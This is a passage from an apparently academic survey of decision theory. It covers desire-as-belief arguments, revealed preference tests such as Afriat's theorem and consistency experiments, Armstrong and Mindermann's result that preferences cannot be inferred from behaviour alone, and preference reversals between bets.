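According to the thesis, after hearing "A or A°", the nurse must desire the long shifts to degree 2/3. If she then learns that they are coming, her credence that they are good falls to 1/2, and her desire must fall with it, which Invariance forbids. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) adds that requiring desire only to be close or proportional to the belief doesn't help, because the gap between desire and belief can be large in either direction. The thesis survives only in special cases, such as when a person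 is already certain whether A is good.

One could object to the colleague. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, doubts that every conditionalisation corresponds to a coherent way of learning something, and "A or A°" is an odd thing to be told. Jeffrey himself, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, says that conditioning on a proposition is right only if you now fully believe it and its relevance to every other proposition has stayed the same. But the information in the last column is ordinary. Employees often have good reason to think that a change won't be both real and welcome, and a rule of rationality that stopped them from learning this would need its own defence.

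### Can learning that something is true change its value?

Several critics have rejected Invariance instead. Williams derives it by assuming that the nurse updates by conditionalisation and that each completely specified possible world keeps its value for her. V(A) is the average value of the worlds in which A is true, weighted by her credences given A. Learning A doesn't change those weights, because they are already conditional on A. If the worlds also keep their values, the average cannot change.

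Lewis thought that a world's value had to stay fixed because a complete description of a world includes what is good in it. He imagined a case in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer excruciating, everlasting pain. He valued this case highly because pain is good in it, but he gave it negligible credence.

In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) agree with Lewis that three claims are inconsistent: desire for A always equals belief that A is good, learning A never changes the desire for A, and A is sometimes correlated with the proposition that A is good. They offer two ways of keeping the first claim.

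One way to keep both the thesis and Invariance is to give up the correlations between factual and evaluative beliefs. Bradley and List treat each possible world as a pair, with all the physical facts in one part and all the facts about goodness in the other. If a person's credence in each pair is the product of her credences in the two parts, no purely factual discovery will affect her purely evaluative beliefs. The thesis and Invariance are then consistent, as long as A is purely factual, A° is purely evaluative and she learns only facts. But few of the nurse's concerns meet these conditions. Whether twelve-hour shifts would be good depends on how many mistakes tired nurses make, so A° is not purely evaluative here. Bradley and List think the thesis is least objectionable when it applies only to complete descriptions of the facts.

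The other way is to keep the correlations and drop Invariance. Suppose the nurse thinks the hospital introduces only changes that help its staff. News that long shifts are coming is then evidence that they are good, and Bradley and List think it unsurprising if the news changes her evaluation. That is right in ordinary life, but in Jeffrey's formula V(A) already reflects this evidence, because its weights are her credences given A. Her credence in A° doesn't reflect it until she learns A. The thesis therefore equates a quantity calculated on the supposition that A is true with one calculated without that supposition, which seems to explain the clash better than a failure of Invariance does.

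Bradley and Stefánsson attack Invariance more directly. A tautology, such as "either I will be paid on Friday or I won't", is never news, so Jeffrey fixed its desirability at zero. If p is the nurse's credence that she will be paid, his formula then requires

p·V(paid) + (1 − p)·V(not paid) = 0.

Suppose being paid is 100 units better than not being paid. At p = 1/2, the desirability of being paid is 50 and that of not being paid is −50. At p = 0.99 they are 1 and −99, since being paid would hardly be news and not being paid would be a shock. When she is certain of being paid, its desirability is zero. Bradley and Stefánsson compare this with Socrates' claim in the *Symposium* that people desire only what they do not already have. Philosophers had overlooked the conflict. Even Jeffrey accepted a thesis that implies Invariance, according to Stefánsson in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*.

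This is a good objection to Lewis's premise, but an awkward defence of the thesis. If learning that something is true makes its desirability neutral, and desirability equals credence in goodness, then the nurse's credence that her friend's recovery is good must drop to the neutral level as soon as she learns that her friend has recovered. "Good" would then have to mean something like "better than expected". Bradley and Stefánsson accept that desirabilities change in this way, but reply that her ordering of the worlds stays the same. But if only the zero point has moved, we can hold it fixed, and Williams's derivation then yields Invariance again.

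### Expected goodness

A simpler repair is to put the supposition on both sides. Campbell (2017) recounts in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that Huw Price proposed V(A) = C(A°|A) in 1989, which means that a rational person desires a thing as much as she would believe it good, supposing it true. In the table, this credence stays at 1/2 after the nurse hears "A or A°" and after she also learns A.

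Price's version still treats goodness as a matter of yes or no, and Bradley and Stefánsson show why that fails even without Invariance. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob have fallen overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so a yes-or-no thesis, which equates desirability with that credence, puts the desirability of saving her close to 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, in that you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. Its desirability should then be close to 2, but a credence cannot exceed 1. If you are 90 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann and 95 per cent sure that it would be good to save both, the thesis implies that Bob's rescue adds only about a twentieth to the desirability of the outcome. If six friends were in the water and saving them all were six times as desirable as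 saving one, your credence that it would be good to save any particular one could be no higher than 1/6.

Some philosophers hoped to save the thesis by measuring desire with causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about instead of what it is evidence for. The example of the drowning friends refutes the yes-or-no version of the thesis even when desire is measured this way. Williams also shows that Lewis's original argument still works on some formulations of causal decision theory, for example when a person is certain how outcomes depend on her acts.

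Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, allows for degrees of goodness. On his proposal, a rational person desires a thing to a degree equal to its expected goodness. If G₁, G₂ and so on are the propositions that the world is good to degree g₁, g₂ and so on, then

V(A) = g₁·C(G₁|A) + g₂·C(G₂|A) + …

The nurse's calculation for dinner stays the same, except that 0.9 and 0.3 now measure how good the world would be in each case. The case of the drowning friends is no longer a problem, because you can be nearly certain that saving Ann would be good and that saving both would be twice as good.

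Broome's equation is consistent with decision theory because it is Jeffrey's formula with the worlds sorted by how good they are. The only added assumption is that a rational person values each complete world exactly as much as she takes it to be good. The equation still holds after she learns A, because learning A doesn't change her credences given A.

Campbell tries to rescue Lewis's original thesis and ends up close to Broome. He keeps Invariance and lets H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. A rational person is certain that it would be good for H to be true and not good for H to be false, so the thesis gives V(H) = 1 and V(not H) = 0. The average of these, weighted by her credences, is C(H), which is the value of the world as she sees it. After she learns A, this value becomes C(H|A), which is also the value of A. By Invariance, A had the same value before she learned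 it, so by the thesis C(A°) = C(H|A). Supposing A a second time changes nothing, so A and A° are independent after every update.

Campbell concludes that Lewis begs the question by drawing A and A° as separate, overlapping regions of credence. But no ordinary proposition that a person is uncertain about can behave as Campbell's A° must. If A° were such a proposition, learning "A or A°" would raise her credence in it, as in the table, but leave C(H|A) unchanged. Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition has a credence that always matches a given conditional credence. Campbell replies that this result is controversial and would amount to a different argument against the thesis. Even so, his derivation looks more like a reason to drop A° than a defence of it. Dropping it leaves V(A) = C(H|A), which is Broome's equation with only two degrees of goodness.

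The problem with A° remains even if we use comparisons instead of exact degrees. In *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, Russell and Hawthorne (2015) consider the principle that, supposing A would be better than B, you should want A more than B. They find that this principle, though it sounds almost undeniable, also has unacceptable consequences in the standard framework. In the published version, Russell and Hawthorne (2016) add that Lewis's results need weaker assumptions than people usually state, so some of the replies to him are misdirected.

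### Goodness that depends on the agent

Lewis also assumes that A° is the same proposition before and after the nurse learns something. Hájek and Pettit drop this assumption. If "long shifts would be good" means "I approve of long shifts", both the sentence's truth and the proposition it expresses depend on the nurse's state of mind. When her credences change, the sentence may then express a different proposition, and her credence in that proposition may still equal her desire. The table doesn't rule this out, because it follows one fixed proposition throughout.

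Lewis anticipated this move and thought it too easy. If we can pick a new proposition for every state of mind, we can nearly always find one with the right credence, but nothing about it makes it the proposition that A is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that some ethical theories give a principled way to choose the proposition. On one such theory, the right act for a person is the one that maximises expected goodness according to her own credences, so what is right for the nurse changes when her evidence changes.

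The drawback is greater for "good". If the nurse calls long shifts good and her manager denies it, each is reporting an attitude, so they no longer contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit suggest that the two may still have something to argue about if they assume that their minds work alike, because a difference in attitude would then be a sign that one of them has gone wrong. Hájek and Pettit also concede that Hume might not have objected. He probably meant to separate desires from beliefs about a world independent of those desires, and beliefs about one's own approval are not of that kind.

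Bradley and Stefánsson use a similar device to reconcile Broome's equation with Jeffrey's zero point. In their version, the set of worlds that count as "good to degree 5" changes as a person learns, much as "five degrees warmer than usual" means one temperature in January and another in July. The ranking of worlds from better to worse can stay fixed and objective. The change is harmless if the numbers only measure how good worlds are relative to what she expects, but it makes her belief that the world is good to degree 5 partly a belief about her own expectations.

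### What the surviving link costs

Decision theory therefore allows a rational person's preferences to follow her expectations of goodness, provided that goodness belongs primarily to whole worlds. She can still calculate how much good to expect from a dinner, but she gives up a separate belief that dinner is good, with a credence that always equals her desire for it. Williams thinks it is natural to want more than this, since people seem to be moved by beliefs such as "giving this money to charity would be good."

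The equation also constrains how we measure goodness. A guaranteed unit of goodness must be as desirable as an even chance of two units or none, so anyone who thinks the guaranteed unit is better must measure goodness in units that already account for the badness of risk. Ittay Nissan-Rozen's *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* (2015) shows that the equation and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

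Broome holds that Hume's followers and opponents can both accept expected goodness, because they can still disagree about what makes a world good. If the nurse's own desires settle how good each world is, the equation only describes how she gets from her desires about whole worlds to her desires about dinners and shifts. If goodness is independent of her desires, the equation requires her to desire what she expects to be good, whether or not she already cares about it. Someone who rejects that requirement can still let moral beliefs influence her choices. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) proposes that a person unsure which moral theory is true should ask how much she desires an option supposing a given theory is true, instead of how much value that theory assigns to it.

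These equations apply only to rational people. Frankfurt's unwilling addict may expect far more good from abstaining and still want the drug more.

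## Can preferences be read off what people choose?

An observer who saw only what Frankfurt's three addicts did couldn't tell them apart. But behaviour is easier to observe than wishes or expectations, and people usually have to give up money or time for what they choose, which they don't have to do for their opinions. Many economists have therefore tried to infer as much as they can from choices alone.

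Paul Samuelson began this programme in 1938 because he thought rankings were as hard to observe as quantities of pleasure. He wanted to state the theory of demand as a set of restrictions on what people buy, "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis". Beck (2024) points out in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that "revealed preference theory" now means at least three things. It can mean a set of tools for constructing utility functions from records of choices, a rule that economists should use no other evidence, or the thesis that a preference is just a pattern in choices. People who reject the rule and the thesis can still use the tools.

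### Testing purchases for consistency

Suppose the nurse buys only apples and pears. One week apples cost $1 and pears $2, and she spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 pears. The next week apples cost $2 and pears $1, and she spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 pears. In the first week, 4 apples and 2 pears would have cost only $8. She could have afforded that basket but chose another, so economists say the basket she bought is directly revealed preferred to it. In the second week, 2 apples and 4 pears would also have cost $8, so that week's purchase reveals the opposite preference.

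Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference forbids this. If someone buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she must never buy the other when she could afford the first. The nurse breaks the axiom by buying more of whichever fruit is more expensive. She may have had a good reason, such as a guest who loves pears. But no single, unchanging ranking on which more fruit is always better could explain both purchases.

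The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time, so it does not rule out longer cycles. Suppose the nurse has $3 a week to spend on a kilo of one fruit.

| | Apples | Pears | Plums | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $3 | $2 | $4 | apples |
| Week 2 | $4 | $3 | $2 | pears |
| Week 3 | $2 | $4 | $3 | plums |

Each week she could have afforded exactly one of the fruits she passed up. Her purchases reveal that she prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples. She is in the same position as the stamp collector, although no two of her purchases break the weak axiom.

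In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which rules out cycles of any length. It also rules out some harmless behaviour, since a person who is indifferent between two equally priced baskets might well buy one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) uses Hal Varian's generalised axiom of 1982, which allows such ties. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the baskets a person buys, and p₁, p₂ and so on the prices at which she buys them. Then p₁·x₂ is what the second basket would have cost at the first prices.

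- A basket x₁ is directly revealed preferred to x₂ if p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂.
- It is revealed preferred to x₂ if a chain of direct comparisons leads from x₁ to x₂.
- The generalised axiom requires that whenever x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, x₁ cost at least as much as x₂ when she bought x₂. In symbols, p₂·x₁ ≥ p₂·x₂.

### From purchases to a utility function

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is all that utility theory requires of a finite record of purchases. The record satisfies the generalised axiom if and only if there is a continuous, increasing utility function on which every basket bought was the best the person could afford. Such a function exists exactly when we can find a number U for each basket and a positive number λ for each purchase such that, for any two purchases s and t,

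Uₜ − Uₛ ≤ λₛ·(pₛ·xₜ − pₛ·xₛ).

Here U is the utility of a basket, and λ is how much utility an extra dollar was worth at the time of the purchase. The inequality means that one basket cannot beat the basket she bought by more than the value of the extra money it would have cost. For the nurse's apples and pears, this gives

U₁ − U₂ ≤ λ₂·(8 − 10) = −2λ₂ and U₂ − U₁ ≤ λ₁·(8 − 10) = −2λ₁.

Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. No utility function fits her purchases.

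Now suppose she had instead spent her second $10 on 1 apple and 8 pears. This basket would have cost $17 in the first week, so the conditions become U₁ − U₂ ≤ −2λ₂ and U₂ − U₁ ≤ 7λ₁. Setting both λs to 1, U₁ to 0 and U₂ to 3 satisfies them. Afriat's method then builds a utility function from these numbers. The utility of a apples and b pears is the smaller of

a + 2b − 10 and 3 + (2a + b − 10).

This function assigns a utility of 0 to her first basket and 3 to her second. In each week, no basket she could have afforded has a higher utility than the one she bought.

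Setting U₂ to 2 or 7 would also have worked, and would have given different rankings of the baskets she never bought. As Crawford and De Rock explain, many rankings usually fit the same purchases, so an economist can recover only limits within which the person's ranking must lie. More purchases at varied prices narrow those limits. Passing the test therefore shows that some ranking could have produced the purchases, but not which one did.

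### How consistent are people?

Most people break the generalised axiom somewhere, so economists also measure by how much. Afriat's efficiency index does this by shrinking the budgets. For a number e between 0 and 1, we count one basket as directly revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most e times what the person spent. The index is the largest e at which the violations disappear. The nurse spent $10 when the other basket cost $8, so her contradiction lasts as long as 10e is greater than 8, and her index is 0.8. Loosely, she wasted up to a fifth of her money.

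One severe violation can lower the index more than many slight ones. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the index can also equal 1 when the axiom fails, if a comparison depends on two baskets costing exactly the same. For example, if the nurse had bought 4 apples and 3 pears in the second week, that basket would have cost exactly $10 in the first week. Her choices would still be contradictory, but shrinking the first budget by even a cent would remove the contradiction.

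In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran one of the largest tests, with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue and a red account by choosing a spot on a line on the screen. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. The slope of the line varied from round to round, so adding a point to the blue account sometimes meant giving up more than one point in the red and sometimes less. At the end, each participant received the earnings from one randomly chosen round, at a quarter of a euro per point.

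The average efficiency index was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for 25,000 simulated participants who chose at random, so people's choices are more orderly than random ones. Choi and colleagues report that 23 per cent of the participants had no violations and 45 per cent scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian suggested. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and other differences. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the score reflects a general ability to make good decisions.

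But consistency is a weak test. Someone who put every point into the blue account in all 25 rounds would score a perfect 1, even though in many rounds the same budget would have bought more points in the red account, which was just as likely to pay. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues combined each participant's choices with the same choices with the accounts swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733. They also note that a person may be consistent because she follows a simple rule instead of working out what she wants. In that case, the ranking that fits her choices may not reflect her preferences.

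Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, asked whether people who are consistent in an experiment are also consistent when they shop. They gave 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China a similar task with 22 rounds and compared the results with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The average consistency scores were almost identical, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated. Among 302 other customers who did three experimental tasks, the correlations between scores on different tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41.

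The high supermarket scores are also less impressive than they look. Chen and colleagues kept each customer's budgets the same but shuffled which division of her money went with which budget. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled records scored higher than the real one, they classed her as an approximate utility maximiser. By this standard, 77 per cent qualified in the experiment but only 23 per cent in the supermarket. A shopper who divides her money in much the same way every month would score well even after shuffling, so failing the test does not prove that she shops at random. Some of the inconsistency came from changing tastes, such as a stronger preference for vegetables in spring, which a utility function that stays the same all year cannot capture. These results count against treating a consistency score as a measure of one general ability, despite its link to wealth in the Dutch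 data.

### What did she think she was choosing?

An observer must decide what the options were before applying any of these axioms. In 1993 Sen described a dinner guest who is offered a fruit basket with one apple left. He takes nothing out of politeness, but he would have taken an apple if there had been two. He therefore chooses nothing over an apple from the smaller menu and an apple over nothing from the larger one, which breaks the weak axiom. His choices still make sense, because he likes apples but doesn't want to take the last one.

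The natural response is to redescribe his options. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different options, and he can consistently rank "taking nothing" between them. This describes the guest correctly, but an observer who knows only what he ate can't tell that it does. And if we can redescribe options whenever we like, nobody ever breaks the axioms. The nurse's fruit purchases become consistent as soon as we distinguish pears for a guest from pears for herself. The theory therefore needs a rule for when two options are the same, and we can't derive that rule from choices alone.

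False beliefs raise a similar problem, as Romeo's choice of poison showed. Hausman also uses a milder case from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. A choice depends on both preference and belief, so an observer can infer one from the choice only if they already know the other.

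Hausman's third objection is that people have preferences between outcomes they cannot choose between. Suppose the nurse is deciding whether to ask her manager for Thursday off. If she asks, the manager may agree, or may take offence and put her on nights for a month. Whether she should ask depends on how strongly she prefers the day off to a month of nights and on what she expects the manager to do. But only the manager can choose between those outcomes. If preferences were only choices, the nurse would have no preference between them, and game theory could not describe her situation. Similarly, a citizen can choose how to vote but not who wins, and her past votes help predict her next one only because they are evidence of which policies and politicians she favours.

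### Is a preference anything more than a choice?

Hausman concludes that a preference is a mental state that, together with beliefs, causes choices. If a preference were the choice itself, "she took the shift because she preferred it" would mean that she took the shift because she took it. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) likewise holds that preferences are real phenomena, even though, like electrons, scientists cannot observe them directly.

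The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need to know what people believe but denies that this refutes the theory. On this view, beliefs help determine what the options are. Once the economist has described the options properly, a preference can still be just a choice the person makes or would make among them. Beck sets out Thoma's two conditions on a proper description. It must fit the person's beliefs about what her actions are and what they will lead to, as long as those beliefs are consistent. It must also include any feature of the situation if her choice would depend on whether she believed the feature was present. The first condition implies that Tony never turned down Pizza Vesuvio, because he did not think it was available. The second requires the description of the dinner guest's option to mention that the apple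 is the last one.

This approach is attractive because economists can ignore what goes on in people's heads. Thoma argues in a companion paper that they would not find the preferences they need there anyway. For example, someone might drink coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to keep calm. To fit both choices, a ranking has to cover options such as "coffee on a day with no meeting", and hardly anyone forms attitudes to such options when choosing a drink.

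Hausman replies that her choices are no more finely described than her thoughts. She merely drank coffee once and tea once. An economist who had watched her for months might still be surprised when she drank tea on a quiet day because she had a sore throat. Ignoring context is an idealisation whether preferences are states of mind or choices. Hausman adds that Thoma's proposal makes choices themselves unobservable. Under it, Tony and Vincent chose different things, although anyone watching would have seen them walk into the same restaurant. On hypothetical choices, he argues that a disposition to choose something if one believed it was available is already a mental preference. He concedes to Guala that committees, animals and robots may have preferences in a broader sense that his account leaves out.

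Beck sides with Hausman and argues that Thoma's view is not special in being able to ignore the details of psychology. A functionalist, who identifies a mental state by its causes and effects, can leave its inner workings just as open. Beck also thinks that Thoma's second condition implicitly brings motives back. The dinner guest's choice depends on whether the apple is the last one, not on whether the basket is wicker, because he cares only about the first. Finding out which features belong in the description therefore means finding out what his preferences respond to.

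Other defenders have tried to show that some choices can explain others. On one account of causation, one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second. Suppose the nurse picks coffee over tea, and would also pick a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If the first choice caused the second, then making her take tea would change which coin toss she picked. But Beck argues that she would still pick the toss for coffee if someone merely nudged her hand towards the tea. Changing both choices would require changing whatever produces them.

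Beck's most persuasive example again comes from Guala. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to happen but believes that nobody else will contribute, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret that there will be no fair is a reason to expect that he would pay if his neighbours did. If preferences are patterns in what people choose, it is hard to see why his regret should be evidence of his preferences before the neighbours have contributed.

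The objection about motives is less damaging than the one about regret. Thoma could reply that an observer can discover which features change someone's choices without any theory about why they do. But this requires the observer to vary those features and see what happens. Often that is impossible, and the observer has to rely on feelings, conversation and knowledge of human nature instead. Both sides accept that an economist also needs to know what the chooser believes, which a list of purchases doesn't show.

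### Allowing for mistakes

So far, the people in these examples have done the best they could given their beliefs. People also make slips and fall into bad habits, so anyone who infers preferences from behaviour needs some account of how the two come apart. The most popular account is the Boltzmann rule, named after a formula in physics. It assumes that people are more likely to choose an option the more utility it has for them, but don't always choose the best one. If A and B are the only options, then

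probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(u(A) − u(B)))).

The number β (beta) measures how rational the person is. Suppose dinner is worth 1 more to the nurse than overtime. If β is 0, she chooses dinner half the time. If β is 1, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and if β is 5, more than 99 per cent of the time. If β is negative, she tends to choose what is worse for her.

The formula multiplies β by the difference in utility, so choices reveal only the product. A nurse who goes to dinner 73 per cent of the time may value it 1 more than overtime and have a β of 1, or value it 2 more and have a β of 1/2. These two descriptions differ only in scale. But she may also value dinner 1 *less* than overtime and have a β of −1, since the product is again 1. In that case she prefers overtime but usually chooses dinner. Researchers exclude this possibility by assuming that β is positive, which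 is sensible but can't be inferred from her choices.

Even when β is positive, the rule treats mistakes as random, and many are not. Suppose the nurse means to go to bed at eleven, but on nine nights out of ten she looks at her phone until one. With β set to 1, the rule implies that staying up is worth about 2.2 more to her than sleep, because 2.2 is the difference at which she would stay up 90 per cent of the time. Another hundred nights like these would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite earlier work showing that repeated errors of this kind lead the method to wrong conclusions. Researchers can add particular biases to the model, such as giving too much weight to the present, but they must first decide which behaviour is a bias.

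### Any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program is used to infer a person's goals from what she does. They describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her policy, π, specifies what she does in every situation she could be in. Her reward function, R, gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation and represents what she wants. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy and represents all her skill, biases and weaknesses. If p(R) = π, the pair (p, R) is a possible explanation of her behaviour.

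They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. The observer can predict what the nurse would do in any situation at all, including ones that will never arise, so there is nothing left to learn by watching her. Their first theorem is that her behaviour still places no limit on what she wants:

*For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.*

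To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given, including R. The second half of the theorem is that for any planner, and any policy the planner can produce, some reward function leads it to that policy. This follows from what "can produce" means.

So the nurse may hate every minute of overtime and have a planner that makes her work it anyway. It would be absurd to believe this about her, but nothing she does could disprove it. Someone acting on her behalf without knowing what she wants has no safe option either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever that person does, the loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

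Three explanations of this kind, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, fit any policy:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she acts |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing: every action scores 0 | She follows her policy whatever she wants |
| Greedy | To do exactly what she does: her actual action scores 1 and any other scores 0 | She takes the action with the highest immediate score |
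| Anti-greedy | Not to do what she does: her actual action scores −1 and any other scores 0 | She takes the action with the lowest immediate score |

The indifferent explanation implies that nothing can go well or badly for the nurse. The greedy one implies that she has never made a mistake and that staying up until one was exactly what she wanted. The anti-greedy one implies that everything she does is a mistake.

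### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't exclude degenerate explanations, such as that a nurse who works nights wants nothing, because these are among the simplest explanations there are. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

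For any explanation (p, R) of the nurse's behaviour, applying p to R gives her policy, so adding one short instruction turns a program for the explanation into a program for the policy. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than any explanation of it. Adding another short instruction, to always follow this policy and set every reward to 0, turns a program for the policy into one for the indifferent explanation. The indifferent explanation is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. The same argument works for the greedy and anti-greedy explanations, since their rewards can be computed directly from the policy.

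A sensible explanation must also specify which of her late nights were mistakes and how large each mistake was. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An explanation of this result has to specify how strong the bias is and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine, not just that it exists. None of this follows from the policy alone, so including it makes the program longer.

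Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this last step is an argument and not a proof. The complexity of an explanation also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has a very short name. Even if a sensible explanation were the simplest, it would have a rival that is almost as simple. The rival reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse it back before doing anything else. In this version, the nurse wants to lose her friends and ruin her health, and she is as bad at doing so as the sensible explanation says she is good at avoiding it. This is the Boltzmann rule with a negative β again, and it adds only a few characters to the program.

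Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Taking running time into account does not exclude the indifferent explanation, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but an explanation that combines the indifferent one for some situations with the greedy one for the rest could still meet that requirement.

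Examining a person's reasoning may help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is playing very confidently. She might stay in because she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and has judged from his manner that he has the better hand. These aims are exact opposites in this situation, yet they lead to the same action. If we could see whether her reasoning used the cards or Bob's manner, we could tell which aim she had. But we would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards, and that requires interpretation too.

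### What has to be added

One proposed remedy is to assume that people make the best use of limited time, memory and attention. On this approach, called resource rationality, many apparent mistakes are sensible ways to save effort. Suppose the hospital phones to offer the nurse a shift on Thursday, and she says yes out of habit. If she had thought about it, she would have remembered dinner and refused. If thinking would lower her utility by 0.4 and dinner is worth 0.3 more than the shift, she does better by following the habit, so her yes is compatible with preferring dinner. If thinking would lower her utility by only 0.1, a resource-rational nurse would think about it and go to dinner. In that case, if we assume she is resource-rational, we can infer from her yes that dinner was worth at most 0.1 more than the shift.

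This improves on the Boltzmann rule because it can explain why the same mistake recurs. It also excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy explanations, since it assumes that people pursue what they want as well as they can. But it doesn't exclude the greedy explanation, in which the nurse is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, so the model needs no allowance for effort. What we infer about her also depends on how much effort thinking takes her, which we can't tell from her saying yes. A researcher would have to measure that effort another way, perhaps by timing her decisions or giving her tasks with a known goal.

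Another reason Armstrong and Mindermann doubt the approach is that many human habits of thought may have been efficient only in the environment where humans evolved. To show that a habit was efficient there, one has to say what it was efficient for, and the obvious answer is survival and reproduction. The nurse's goals are different, so an account of what her habits evolved to do could misdescribe what she wants.

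Another approach is to learn a person's planner from tasks in which her goal is known, and then use it to interpret the rest of her behaviour. This works only if she makes similar mistakes in both. Among the shoppers Chen and colleagues studied, those who passed as approximate utility maximisers in the experiment were no more likely than the others to pass in the supermarket (22.5 against 23.1 per cent). A consistency score is much cruder than a full description of someone's planner, so this isn't a direct test. But it suggests that a model of a person's errors in one setting may be a poor guide to her errors in another.

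Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a reasonable way of pursuing it. People use such assumptions all the time. Most of us would say that the nurse would rather sleep than look at her phone until one, and that the last digits of a social security number are no reason to pay more for wine. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to computers, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that if people agree about who is being irrational, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour.

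Stating these assumptions is better than hiding them in a formula, but it does not make them correct. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study of Allais's gambles in which people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An assumption that seems obvious to an observer may therefore reflect where she grew up or an argument she recently heard.

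In practice, which shoppers a researcher identifies as poor decision-makers also depends on what she assumes about their tastes. When Chen and colleagues assumed only that shoppers had some ranking on which more food is better, a shopper's consistency in one year was only weakly related to her consistency in another. When they added assumptions about the form of her preferences, such as that the amounts she buys rise in proportion to her income, consistency scores for different years and different kinds of food became more strongly correlated. The correlation between consistency in the supermarket and consistency in the experiment stayed close to zero.

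Better predictions can show that a model is wrong, for example if it implies that the nurse will go to bed early on a night when she doesn't. But they can't show which assumptions are right, because once a model predicts everything she does, so do the greedy explanation and the explanation with every sign reversed. To choose between them, we need other evidence, such as her annoyance when the alarm rings or the app she installs to lock her phone at eleven. These are also things she does, and they point to a preference for sleep only if we assume that people are usually annoyed by what they don't want, which is easy to accept. Asking her would be just as natural, although Armstrong and Mindermann note that the order of the questions can change what people say about their own values.

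## What do people report when asked for their preferences or values?

The nurse can tell an observer whether she would rather sleep than look at her phone, explain what keeps her up, and rank options she has never had. Her answer may not match what she does. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) traces research on this gap to the 1930s and notes that people may act against their preferences because their circumstances constrain them. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that her answer was false. The harder problem is that she may have no settled preference until someone asks, so two reasonable ways of asking could produce different answers.

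### Two bets

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) used pairs of bets to test whether people's choices match the prices they set. In one pair, the "P bet" gives a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The "$ bet" gives a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted that many people would choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet.

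In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of the 173, 127 (73 per cent) reversed at every opportunity: whenever they had chosen the P bet, they later asked more for the $ bet. If the price a person names is worth exactly as much to him as the bet, his answers amount to

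P bet ≻ $ bet ~ price of $ bet ≻ price of P bet ~ P bet.

The chain ends where it began, so no transitive ranking on which more money is better can contain all of it.

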